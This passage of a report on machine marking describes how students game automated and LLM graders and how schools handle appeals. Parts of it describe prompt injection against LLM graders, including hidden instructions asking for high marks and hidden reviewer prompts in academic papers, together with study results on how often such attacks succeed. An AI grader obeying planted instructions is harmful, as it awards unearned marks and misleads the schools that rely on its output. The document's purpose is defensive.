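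Instruction-like text looks like much stronger evidence, but it can get into an answer by accident, as *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* points out. A student might ask the marker to ignore an unfinished paragraph. Some teachers also plant hidden instructions. Fisher (2026) reports in *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm* that Jason Gibson, a professor, put one in an exam to catch students who pasted the questions into a chatbot. One student successfully contested her grade after explaining that dark mode had made the text visible and she had taken it for part of the exam instructions.

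Code written only to pass the tests is easier to confirm, because it fails on new inputs. The student may still be innocent, since beginners sometimes type in the expected outputs to get started and forget to replace them.

### Keyword lists and copied text

In 2020 Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. He told his mother that the mark appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers, and she realised that software was marking them. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the two worked out how to get 100% by including specific keywords. Other pupils pasted the question into the answer box, and one told a reporter that this earned full credit "pretty much every time", according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To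 Grade Exams* (2020).

The Independent reported that Edgenuity had published the rule on its website. For activities that used keywords, an answer with none of them got 0%, and an answer with at least one got 100%. The rule therefore also gave wrong marks to honest pupils, since a wrong answer could get full marks for happening to include a keyword and a correct answer that used none got nothing. Teachers could review the marks, but one pupil complained that if teachers were looking at the answers, they did not care.

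More than 20,000 American schools used the platform, though Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* notes that short answers were only a small part of the work. Anyone who sorted the full-mark answers by length, or searched them for text from the question, would probably have found the trick within an hour.

Repeating text is an older trick. FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, an archived report from a group critical of standardised testing, describes how a Virginia pupil, Zachary VanDerwerker, tested his school's new ETS essay-scoring system by starting his essay with repeated statements that he just wanted to see if the program worked. The system gave the essay a 4, the highest mark. This was only one essay, by the son of a campaigner for test reform, but ETS's own testers also found that repetition fooled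 e-rater.

Utah guarded against both tricks in its state writing test, SAGE. From 2017–18, the scoring engine flagged an essay if at least 70% of it was repeated or copied from the reading passages, according to Jordan School District's *Changes to the SAGE Writing Assessment Scoring Engine 2017-2018*. A person then marked the flagged essay, and it got the lowest score only if the flag was correct. The notice does not give the marks such essays had earned before, so it is better evidence that Utah took a precaution than that the tricks had worked.

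The new flags also showed that many pupils copied because they did not know how to use evidence from a text in their own writing. The district advised teachers to give them practice in quoting a passage and then explaining it. Utah's procedure was safer than the one in Texas, where an essay with 80% copied text got a zero that nobody checked.

### Memorised templates in PTE Academic

People take the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE Academic) to qualify for university places and visas. Some candidates memorise a template, which is an essay with gaps, and fill the gaps with words from the question. Templates are harder to recognise than copied text because each one looks like a fluent, relevant essay the first time a marker sees it. The marker has to see nearly the same sentences several times before realising that the candidates did not compose them.

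Software can compare far more essays than a marker can remember. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's method for detecting templated essays. The software searches each answer for short runs of words that closely match a known template or the question, then measures how much of the answer lies outside those matches. A statistical model trained on human judgements uses these measurements to estimate whether the answer relies heavily on templates. Ordinary linking phrases such as "in conclusion" should not count against a candidate.

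Samant and colleagues tested the model on 106 essays. It flagged 32 of the 55 that people considered heavily templated and none of the other 51. The cautious setting missed more than four in ten templated essays, which may be acceptable to protect honest candidates. But with only 51 essays in the second group, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes how Pearson checked a larger random sample before letting its detectors change marks. Two people judged 2,000 essays without seeing the software's result, and they agreed on 1,530. The software flagged 16 essays that both people had passed, or about 1% of the 1,530. The false-alarm rate among honest essays was higher, because the 1,530 also include essays that both people considered templated. If half of the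 1,530 were honest, the rate would be about 2%.

Pearson's reviewers then reread the 16 essays and decided that the software had been right about all of them. Each essay did contain a lot of text from known templates, which anyone can check. But the reviewers knew by then that the software had flagged these essays, which could have swayed their judgement. The calculation also left out the 470 essays on which the first two people disagreed, which were the hardest cases.

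From 2022, the software gave a zero to any answer above a set threshold. In 2024, Pearson added human markers to grade the content of two speaking tasks, and showed them a label indicating how strong the software's evidence of templates was. A trial with 998 candidates found a correlation of 0.95 between speaking scores with and without the human markers. But the markers could not see the labels, so the trial did not test whether the labels influence them.

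Pearson widened human marking again on 7 August 2025. Pearson (2025) said that AI would work with human experts to better detect copied or unoriginal answers. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, human markers and AI now both score the content of seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. If their scores differ, a second person decides. The software alone still marks pronunciation and fluency.

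Candidates adapted to the detectors by switching templates. Samant and colleagues found that the share of flagged answers jumped after each new version and then fell over the following months. Social media users complained that the "algorithm had changed" and recommended new templates. A fall in flags can therefore mean that students have changed their trick rather than stopped. To check, staff can search recent high-scoring answers for long phrases that many of them share, as Pearson does to find new templates.

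The effort also improved some of the advice candidates get. More online videos now warn that a template alone won't earn a high score and that candidates need to address the question in correct English.

### Prompt injection by students

The largest documented case of students trying prompt injection comes from a 1,028-student course on generative AI at National Taiwan University in spring 2024. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen et al., 2024) reports that 47% of the students tried to manipulate the LLM grader into giving them a higher mark. The course did not forbid such attempts.

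The design made exploits easy. Students ran the grader themselves, up to about 80 times for a two-week assignment, and submitted whichever result they liked best. A program then took the mark from the grader's text. A student could therefore get a higher mark by making the grader write one in the expected format, or by rerunning the grader until random variation produced one. Few courses have both students interested in AI and so many attempts without penalty, so 47% is a poor forecast for other courses. But the result shows that many ordinary students will try a trick when it is easy and no rule forbids it.

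Some teachers set such attacks as coursework. OpenAI's *The assignment was to hack the grader* describes how Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, assigned her students to hack a grader. Confirmed cases since 2025 of students using prompt injection to cheat in coursework are hard to find. The best-known confirmed cases of prompt injection involve researchers. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* relays a finding that 17 papers, with lead authors at 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. Most of the papers were in computer science.

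The lack of confirmed student cases is not very reassuring, because a failed attempt usually leaves no trace in the grader's output. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 grading trials on student essays and research papers, most of them with a simple added instruction. Three leading models of the time gave marks only 2.6 percentage points higher on average when the instruction was present, and they mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave marks nearly 20 points higher.

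A school that relies on its grader to flag attacks will therefore miss nearly all of them. The school needs a separate check that searches the full text of each file, including anything too small or too pale to see. Failed attempts also matter, because the student may find a better method or the next version of the model may be more vulnerable.

### AI-assisted writing

Students can also raise their marks from a scoring engine without trying to fool it. Jiangang Hao, a research director at ETS, describes a comparison of AI-generated and human GRE essays in *AI-assisted Writing* (2026). The scoring engine, e-rater, gave the AI essays higher marks than trained human raters did. The engine had been trained on human essays, in which good grammar and clear organisation usually went with good reasoning. An LLM produces polished, orderly prose even when the argument is weak, so these features are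 no longer reliable evidence of the writer's ability.

Hao insists that the results do not mean e-rater is flawed, only that the assumptions behind such engines no longer hold. The distinction matters little to a school that relies on the marks, since they are too high either way. Hao also does not give the size of the gap, which a school would need to judge how urgent the problem is.

Where the rules forbid AI, Hao recommends screening answers for AI-generated text before scoring. Hao also recommends giving more weight to evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis. Screening does not help in a course that allows AI, so only changing what the engine rewards can correct the marks there. Detection of AI essays was highly accurate in the study, but Hao expects detectors to need constant updates as new models appear. The problem mainly affects homework, because a supervised exam can block access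 to AI tools.

LLM graders may have the same weakness. A teaching assistant told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT had graded an obviously AI-written paper "really, really well". That is one person's account of one paper, but a school can easily test its own grader by mixing AI-written essays into a sample that people have marked blind.

### How often a flag is right

Detectors usually look better in tests than in use, because cheats are much more common in the test set than among real students. The best detector in Li and colleagues' tests of prompt injection caught 93.9% of the altered answers, its recall. Of the answers it flagged, 99.6% were altered, its precision. But half of the test answers had been altered. The share of honest answers it flagged was:

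False-alarm rate = 0.939 × (0.004 ÷ 0.996) = 0.0038, or about 0.4%

The table applies these rates to 10,000 answers.

| Share of answers with an attack | Attacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,695 | 19 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 939 | 34 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 94 | 37 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 38 | 20% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but a smaller share of its flags are correct when cheating is rarer. If 1 student in 100 cheats, about seven flags in ten are correct. If 1 in 1,000 does, only about two in ten are. In the second case, a school that automatically gave every flagged student a zero would punish 38 honest students and nine who cheated.

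Repeated checks increase this risk. If the same detector checks 20 answers from each student in a year and its mistakes are independent, about 7% of honest students will get at least one false flag. But mistakes are rarely independent. A student whose style resembles the patterns the detector is designed to find may be flagged repeatedly, and staff could easily mistake this for proof of habitual cheating.

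A person should therefore read each flagged answer before the school imposes any penalty. Even with 1 cheat in 100, staff have only about 131 flagged answers in 10,000 to read, which takes about 11 hours at five minutes each. Reading them also shows how well the detector works on real students. If staff confirm only 10 of the first 50 flags, the school knows that four in five were wrong.

A marker who sees an instruction to award full marks can be fairly sure of what it is, but can't establish whether an AI wrote an essay just by reading it. Refuting a mistaken accusation of AI use can take a lot of work. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) describes the case of Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown. Software from Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection company, flagged as AI-written an assignment that she had drafted over two days. She got her grade back after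 sending the head of her department 15 pages of screenshots and notes. A student who had kept no drafts might not have succeeded.

### Handling a flagged answer

A flagged answer first needs a fair mark from a second marker, who should not see the flag, the machine's mark, the student's name or any text addressed to the grader. If the student copied the question into the answer, only the student's own words count. A program gets credit for the cases it solves on new inputs. An essay that may be AI-written is harder to mark because nobody can remove the AI's part, so the marker should judge the essay as it stands and leave authorship to a separate process. The assistant who spoke to Fortune did something similar, taking marks off for missing evidence and citations but not for the use of AI.

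Some academics lower students' grades when they suspect AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use*. This penalizes students without accusing them, so they have no chance to respond. A reader commented that essays of the same quality should get the same grade unless someone can show an infringement.

Monash University Malaysia's *Academic integrity* requires staff who suspect a breach to stop marking the work and report it at once. This prevents markers from using the grade to punish suspected misconduct, but a student who is later cleared must still wait for a mark. Having someone else mark the work blind during the investigation avoids that delay. The school can withhold the result until the case ends if its rules require it.

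Different people should then decide whether there was misconduct. They need to know which rule the student may have broken, whether the student knew it, and what evidence exists besides the detector's score. They should also question the student soon. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a case summary from the student complaints body for England and Wales, describes an international student called to an oral examination after Turnitin flagged some coursework. The university gave the work a zero because the student did not show a good understanding of it. The student said that the work was hard to remember so long after submission, and that they had used the writing tool Grammarly believing the rules allowed it. The OIA found the complaint justified.

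While the case continues, the team can repair the weakness and look for other answers that gained from it, including those marked before anyone noticed. Suppose the team learns from a flagged answer that copying the question adds two marks. A search of 3,000 answers finds 85 that contain large parts of the question, and 60 of those students seem to have quoted it for ordinary reasons. The team needs to re-mark all 85, because the grader may have given any of them marks for the copied text. The search doesn't show that all 85 students cheated, so the new marks should not come with accusations.

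The team also has to decide what to publish. Students should learn that a weakness existed, how many marks changed, and what the rules now forbid. It makes sense to withhold the exact method until the repair has passed a test, and the details of a detector for longer. Utah gave teachers the 70% limit in its notice, which helped them warn pupils who quoted too much but also revealed how much copying would escape the flag. Secrecy has limits too, since PTE candidates noticed each change themselves. A detector's false-alarm rate is safe to publish, and accused students need it.

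### Misconduct or a fault in the test?

A reader who commented on Schneier's *Hacking AI-Graded Tests* in 2020 argued that tailoring an answer to the grading system is not cheating. If a teacher who likes puppies gives extra marks for mentioning them, the teacher is at fault, and so is a grader that gives full marks to a jumble of words. The Edgenuity case supports this view, because the company had published a rule that one keyword earned 100% and the pupils followed it. Students have always studied what examiners reward, and schools usually encourage them to.

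Many students who use a trick do not intend to cheat. Hughes and Clesham say "gaming" rather than "cheating" because intent varies so much. Some PTE candidates speak like robots or repeat phrases to fill a silence because a coach told them that the software prefers it. This advice is bad and may even lower their scores.

The argument for treating exploitation as misconduct is that universities and employers rely on marks as evidence of a student's skill. Someone who knowingly submits a list of keywords obtains false evidence, and where places are limited, an honest student may lose one. A weakness in the grader does not entitle students to exploit it, just as a poor lock on an exam cupboard does not entitle them to read the papers. The comparison with the teacher's puppies also fails for prompt injection, because an instruction to the grader is not an attempt to answer the question. A student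 who hides such an instruction presumably knows that a human marker would object.

Both arguments are right about some cases. Keyword lists and memorised phrases are still answers, however bad, so the natural response is to give them the low mark they deserve and fix the grader. Punishment is hard to justify unless the student broke a clear rule. Hidden instructions and programs deliberately written to imitate a solution are closer to tampering, and a school can reasonably treat them as misconduct if it told students in advance that it would. In the Taiwanese course, no rule forbade prompt injection, so penalising students afterwards would have been unfair.

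The rules should forbid specific acts, such as adding text intended to influence the grader or writing code that recognises the tests. A rule against "gaming the system" is too vague, because it could cover ordinary exam technique. The school should also let students report a weakness without penalty. VanDerwerker wrote in his essay that he was testing the program, and if a school punished him for that, students would probably not report the next fault.

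## Giving students a route of appeal

Every safeguard misses some wrong marks, and the student who wrote the answer has as much reason as anyone to look for them. An appeal gives that student a way to get the mark corrected. It usually starts with a re-mark, a fresh marking of the answer, which Texas calls a rescore. Texas schools requested more than 64,000 re-marks of reading tests in spring 2026, so the state is a good place to study appeals against machine marking.

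### What students need before they can appeal

Students are unlikely to question a machine's mark if they don't know that a machine gave it. Texas's scoring engine had been marking most written answers for nearly two years when the Texas Education Agency published its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), but none of the 60 questions is about machine marking or re-marks. A bill introduced that year, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to parental rights regarding the use of machine grading*, would have required written notice to parents whenever software marked a written answer. Texas districts must now tell parents each time state results are available, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8*. Two more sentences in that message could explain who marked the essay and how to ask for a re-mark.

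Students also need to see their answers. When Texas first used the engine in December 2023, the Texas Education Agency let district staff view only answers that had scored zero, by appointment, and refused to discuss the marking criteria or re-marks there. It wanted to keep the questions secret so that it could reuse them. Parents can now see their child's answers to the spring tests online, and from spring 2026 districts can download written answers in bulk, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* (2025). But the agency offers parents this question-by-question view only for the spring tests, and many students who sit the December tests are retaking an exam they need for a diploma.

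Seeing the student's answer and score is still not enough to judge whether the mark is wrong. Texas reports essay scores from 0 to 10, and the Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* describes a 5 as "Between Limited and Partially Developed", which doesn't tell a parent what the essay lacks. The mark for each criterion would help, as would an example of an essay that earned the next mark up. Clearer criteria may also improve the marking. Kay and colleagues suggested that LLMs might judge very good and very bad essays better if each band had a distinct description instead of a word such as "excellent", according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*.

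The appeal period should start on the day the student can see all this. For the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency (2026) accepted re-mark requests from 15 to 29 January, but parents could not see the results online until 28 January. A parent who relied on the website had about a day to read the result and persuade the district to act. The district also had to supply a purchase order number before the agency would process the request, according to the agency's *Reporting Events*. The agency had changed its usual dates that winter to introduce a new kind of re-mark, so other rounds may have given parents longer.

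### The second marking

The re-marker should be a person who had no part in the first marking and can't see the machine's mark, since people who see a mark tend to give one closer to it. In Texas, people do all the re-marking, but the Texas Education Agency's public guide does not state whether they see the original score. If they do, some wrong scores will go uncorrected on appeal, and the published figures will make the first marking look more accurate than it was.

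An exam board also has to decide when a re-marker may change a mark. The simplest rule is that the new mark replaces the old one. Since 2016, England has used a stricter rule for GCSEs and A levels. The reviewing examiner sees the original marks and may change them only to correct an error, not to substitute another reasonable opinion. Without this rule, students who asked for a review would get a second chance at a generous examiner, which would be unfair to students who didn't ask.

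That rule works less well for a machine's mark, because a scoring engine leaves no reasoning to check, whereas a reviewer can often follow a human examiner's notes and decide whether the reasoning was sound. A blind re-mark avoids this problem. To keep appeals from becoming just a second chance at a higher mark, the board can set a tolerance based on how much two trained markers usually differ. For example, if they are usually within one mark of each other, a re-mark two marks higher replaces the original. A one-mark difference goes to a third reader only if it would change the student's result.

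Students should be able to appeal a mark without explaining why it is wrong. A 12-year-old can't be expected to cite the marking criteria, and the re-marker should judge the answer, not the complaint. Students should be asked only whether any text is missing from their answer, because a technician has to look into that.

In 2025, India's Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), which runs one of the world's largest sets of school exams, changed the order of its procedure so that students get a copy of their marked paper before deciding whether to request a re-evaluation. Re-evaluation can raise or lower the mark, and the board charges for it by the question, so a student with one doubtful answer doesn't have to pay for a re-mark of the whole paper.

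### What the Texas figures show

KSAT published the state's totals for the reading tests, and the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gave an earlier count of the scores that rose in 2025.

| Spring tests | Re-mark requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not given | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by the end of July | 28% |
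| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | 21% |

The first row may not be comparable with the others, because Dallas alone reported requesting reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, more than the figure for the whole state. One count may be of tests and the other of answers, or Dallas may have included other subjects or test dates.

The figure of 13,300 probably excludes the automatic re-marks that Texas began in December 2025 for students just below a performance level, although KSAT's report does not specify this. At Northside's rate of 23%, Texas would have automatically re-marked more than 700,000 of its 3.2 million reading tests, and 13,300 rises would be a success rate of under 2%. Even at a tenth of Northside's rate, fewer than 10% of re-marks would have succeeded. Districts that published their results reported much higher success rates, so it is more likely that about one request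 in five succeeded.

Districts choose tests whose scores they expect to rise, as the agency pointed out to a superintendent in 2025, so one in five is not the engine's error rate. Districts also seem to have started with the most promising tests. From 2025 to 2026, the number of requests grew by about 43,000 and the number of successful ones by about 7,100, or about one in six of the extra requests.

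State officials prefer to emphasise that few scores change. The 13,300 are about 0.4% of all the reading tests, but this figure is misleading too. Nobody asked for a re-mark of the other 98%, so 0.4% is only the minimum share of students whose scores would rise after a re-mark.

The random sample from 2024 is a better guide. The engine's score for ideas differed from the human score on 39 to 51% of essays, depending on the question, and the averages were almost equal, so human markers probably gave the higher score on about a fifth to a quarter. If Texas re-marked essays at random and kept only the increases, it might raise scores about as often as the districts' requests did in 2026. The comparison is rough, because some requests were for short answers, on which markers agree more often, but it shows that ordinary disagreement between markers can produce a success rate of one in five.

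Many appeals also succeed when people do the marking, as in England's exams. In summer 2019, the last exams before the pandemic, schools challenged about 5% of GCSE and A-level grades, and roughly a fifth of those, or about 1% of all grades, changed, according to Ofqual's yearly statistics. These numbers can't be used to rank the English and Texas systems, because an English grade is harder to change than a Texas score, since a mark can rise without reaching the next grade.

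By the end of July 2025, scores had risen on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts had submitted statewide for re-marking. In Dallas, 85% of about 450 scores rose, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. Ordinary disagreement in scoring is a poor explanation for these results. One possible cause is the automatic zeros, which nearly 16% of third-grade essays received in 2024. If districts submitted many essays like these, a person read them for the first time in the re-mark. The agency could test this by counting how many of the raised essays had a condition code.

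Several districts used the high success rates as evidence when they sued the state over its testing system. Chief Justice Scott Brister ruled against them in July 2025. He wrote that a re-mark shows whether the machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That is true of a single essay, but it is less convincing when most re-marks for one grade raise the score by a lot. Even then, someone needs to read the essays to find out why the scores rose.

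### Were machine marks worse than human ones?

Of the scores that rose in 2026, 58% had first come from the machine and 42% from a person. In 2024 the machine alone marked about 72% of answers. If it marked a similar share in 2026, its scores were raised less often than those given by people, which might suggest that they were more reliable.

That conclusion depends on how many requests concerned machine marks, which the state has not published. The table shows the success rates under three assumptions.

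| Share of requests about machine marks | Machine marks raised | Human marks raised |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The same published figures are therefore consistent with machine marks being raised either half as often or twice as often as human marks. Knowing the mix would show which row is right, but the comparison would still be unfair because routing sends the most doubtful answers to people. A fair test would re-mark a random sample and compare the results for machine and human marks on similar answers. The figures do show that people gave about 5,600 of the scores that were later corrected, so going back to human marking would not remove the need for appeals.

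### Who asks and who pays

Texas charges a district $50 for each appealed test whose score does not rise. The agency will not lower scores, so the fee is the only risk. KSAT collected 2026 results from several districts, and the last column is calculated from them.

| District | Tests submitted | Result | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | More than 5,100 | 34% raised | About $168,000 |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 597 | 144 changed (24%) | $22,650 |
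| Northside | 60 | 3 reached a higher level | Up to $2,850 |
| Somerset | 4 | 3 raised | $50 |
| North East | 0 | – | $0 |

Statewide, the 51,000 unsuccessful requests would have cost districts about $2.6 million. The essays are limited to 2,300 characters, not counting spaces, and a trained person can read one in a few minutes. The fee is therefore probably well above the cost of marking, although administration adds to that cost.

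A fee discourages requests made just in case, and the state would need many more markers if every family asked for a rescore. But it discourages some districts and families much more than others. Writing for a Texas teachers' association, Cave (2025) noted in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* that many districts have deficit budgets and cannot easily risk the fee. A large district can also spread the risk over thousands of tests, while a parent risks $50 on one. Ben Jones, principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, told The Dallas Morning News that his students' parents, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to take that risk.

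His district paid instead. It submitted 59 of the school's tests in 2025. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven of those went from a fail to a pass. One of those students could stay in a basketball class, and another had room for an advanced course. At a school whose district didn't apply, students with equally good essays would have taken the remedial classes.

Whether districts request re-marks depends as much on knowing about them as on money. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the growth in requests to media coverage and to superintendents talking to one another. In 2026, more than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks applied. Nearly 90% of those that applied had at least one score raised, so some that didn't apply would probably have gained as well.

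Districts also have their own interest in re-marks, because test results determine each school's official rating from A to F, and repeated low ratings can lead to a state takeover. Dallas estimated that re-marks had improved the ratings of five schools. After Arlington's re-marks, 38 schools received higher scores in December 2025, according to the Austin Chronicle. North East applied for none after deciding that re-marks would not benefit its scores or ratings. That may be a sensible use of public money, but correcting the score of a student whose essay deserves three more points does little for a school's rating if the student is far from any boundary. Families therefore need a way to apply without the district's agreement.

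The automatic re-marks help with part of this problem. They are free, are done by people and don't have to be requested. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* (2025) requires them where one more point for writing would take the student to the next level. The requirement takes effect in 2027–28, but the Texas Education Agency has already introduced the re-marks, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Somerset found that the state had already re-marked most of the answers its schools had wanted to submit. An official in another district told The Texas Tribune that, since students one point short were now covered, the district had submitted answers from students who were two points short.

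### Should a mark be able to fall?

A rule that marks can only rise makes marking more generous, even if every marker is fair. Suppose that two markers make independent errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each is right on average, but the higher of their two marks is too high on average:

Average excess = s ÷ √π ≈ 0.56 × s

If s is one point, students who get a re-mark gain about half a point on average from luck alone. A third marking would raise that gain to about 0.85 points, so a board should allow only one re-mark under this rule.

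The effect is strongest where re-marking is limited to students just below a boundary. Suppose that 1,000 students are one point short of a pass and another 1,000 have exactly the pass mark. A second marker would raise the marks of 20% of each group and lower the marks of another 20%. If only the first group gets a re-mark, 200 more students pass, although nobody's writing has improved. If both groups get one and marks can fall, 200 students move from fail to pass and 200 from pass to fail, so the pass rate does not change.

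Texas had no automatic re-marks in spring 2025 but had them in spring 2026, so part of any rise in reading results between those years could come from the re-marks. The agency records the original and new scores of each essay it re-marks automatically, so it could easily publish the pass rate with and without the changes.

The greater harm of a wrong fail is one good reply to this objection. Another is that fear of losing marks would discourage the students with the most to lose from appealing, and they may have the strongest cases. A third is that a student who has already made plans based on a published mark has some claim to keep it.

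None of these replies helps where places are limited, because a student who gains from a lucky re-mark takes a place from another. In such exams, a board should let re-marks lower marks as well as raise them, after warning students and getting their consent, as England does. Where a mark only decides whether a student passes, an upward-only rule is easier to defend. It is fairest when every student below the pass boundary gets a re-mark without having to ask.

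### Reasons and an independent stage

The reply to an appeal should contain the old and new marks for each criterion, a short explanation written by the re-marker, and a statement of whether there was a fault in the system. Most students whose mark stays the same will accept a reason from a person who has read their work. If a student does not accept it, someone outside the marking team should look at the case.

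In England a school can appeal to the exam board after a review, then ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed its procedures. Ofqual does not mark the paper again. A procedural check like this can still reveal that the re-marker saw the first mark when the rules forbade it, or that a deadline passed before the student could see the answer.

University students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the OIA after finishing their university's own procedure. By law the OIA can't consider matters of academic judgement, which include the mark an essay deserves, and most universities exclude these from their own appeals too. If a lecturer copied a chatbot's mark without reading the essay, a student could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because no academic made a judgement. That would be harder to argue if the lecturer read the essay quickly and agreed with the chatbot.

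That argument seems to be untested. According to *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), an article by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, the AI cases that the OIA has published are about misconduct. A university that uses an automatic grader shouldn't wait for a ruling. It can change its regulations to let students appeal on the ground that no qualified person has marked their work, or it can let every student have one human re-mark without giving grounds.

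Universities may also receive more appeals, because chatbots make them easy to write. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau cites research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, that found signs of AI in 51% of a sample of complaint files. The firm advises universities not to treat complaints written with AI as less credible, and not to answer them with decisions written by AI. Students have much less reason to write a long complaint if they can use a short form just to request a re-mark.

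### Looking for similar errors after a successful appeal

A mark raised on appeal may reflect an isolated disagreement, or it may be the first sign of a fault that affected many students who did not appeal. Somebody on the team should read each answer whose mark rose and record a likely cause. Checking other students' answers is worthwhile if the rise is larger than the usual difference between two human markers, an answer automatically given zero deserved marks, text is missing, or several raised answers to one question have something in common.

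Suppose that 6,000 students answer an essay question and 40 appeal. Twelve get a higher mark, and eight of those twelve essays contain a lot of dialogue. A search finds 150 such essays among the 6,000. People re-mark a random 30 of them without seeing the first marks and find that 18 deserve a higher mark. This suggests that the automatic grader marked roughly 63 to 113 of the 150 too low, yet only eight of those students got a correction by appealing. Re-marking the other 120 essays would take 20 hours at ten minutes each. The team should do this and raise any marks that are too low, without waiting for students to appeal.

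The Texas agency told the Austin Chronicle that if its monitoring during the scoring period shows that the engine does not match human scoring well enough, the agency stops the engine, reprograms it and has all the affected answers scored again. Appeals should be able to start the same process. When 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring receive higher scores, someone should mark a random sample of the third-grade essays that nobody submitted. The agency already corrects scores without an appeal in its yearly review of short typed answers, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported.

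Appeals can't replace a random sample, because students rarely complain about marks that are too high. If a grader pulls marks towards the middle, as ChatGPT did with the bioscience essays, almost all the justified appeals will come from strong students. The team would learn nothing from those appeals about the weak essays that passed.

### A model notice and timetable

This notice suits an exam in which the mark decides only whether a student passes. If an appeal can lower a mark, the board should say so in the third paragraph and ask for the student's consent.

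> Software marked your essay, and no person has read it. The software learned from essays that trained people had marked. Below you can see your essay as the software received it, your mark for each criterion, and an essay that earned the next mark up. If any of your text is missing, please tell us straight away. You can ask for a person to mark your essay again. This is free, and you don't have to give a reason. The marker won't see your first mark. Your mark may go up, but it won't go down. You, a parent or your school can ask by [date] at [address], and you don't need your school's permission. We will send you the result and the reasons by [date]. If you think we handled your request unfairly, [independent body] can look into it.

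The board should change the first paragraph if a person has read the essay. Day 0 in the timetable is the day the student can first see the mark and the answer, and all periods are in calendar days.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | People re-mark the essays of all students just below the pass mark |
| Day 0 | Students receive their marks, their answers and the notice |
| Days 0 to 21 | Students can request a re-mark |
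| Within 5 days of an urgent request | A person re-marks the work of any student whose diploma or place depends on it, and the board tells the college that an appeal is under way |
| Within 14 days of any other request | A person re-marks the work and the student gets the result with reasons |
| Every week from day 0 | The team reads the answers whose marks rose and looks for shared causes |
| Within 28 days of the result | The student can ask the independent body to review the case |
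| Day 60 | The board publishes the number of requests and changed marks for each question, student group and type of first marker |
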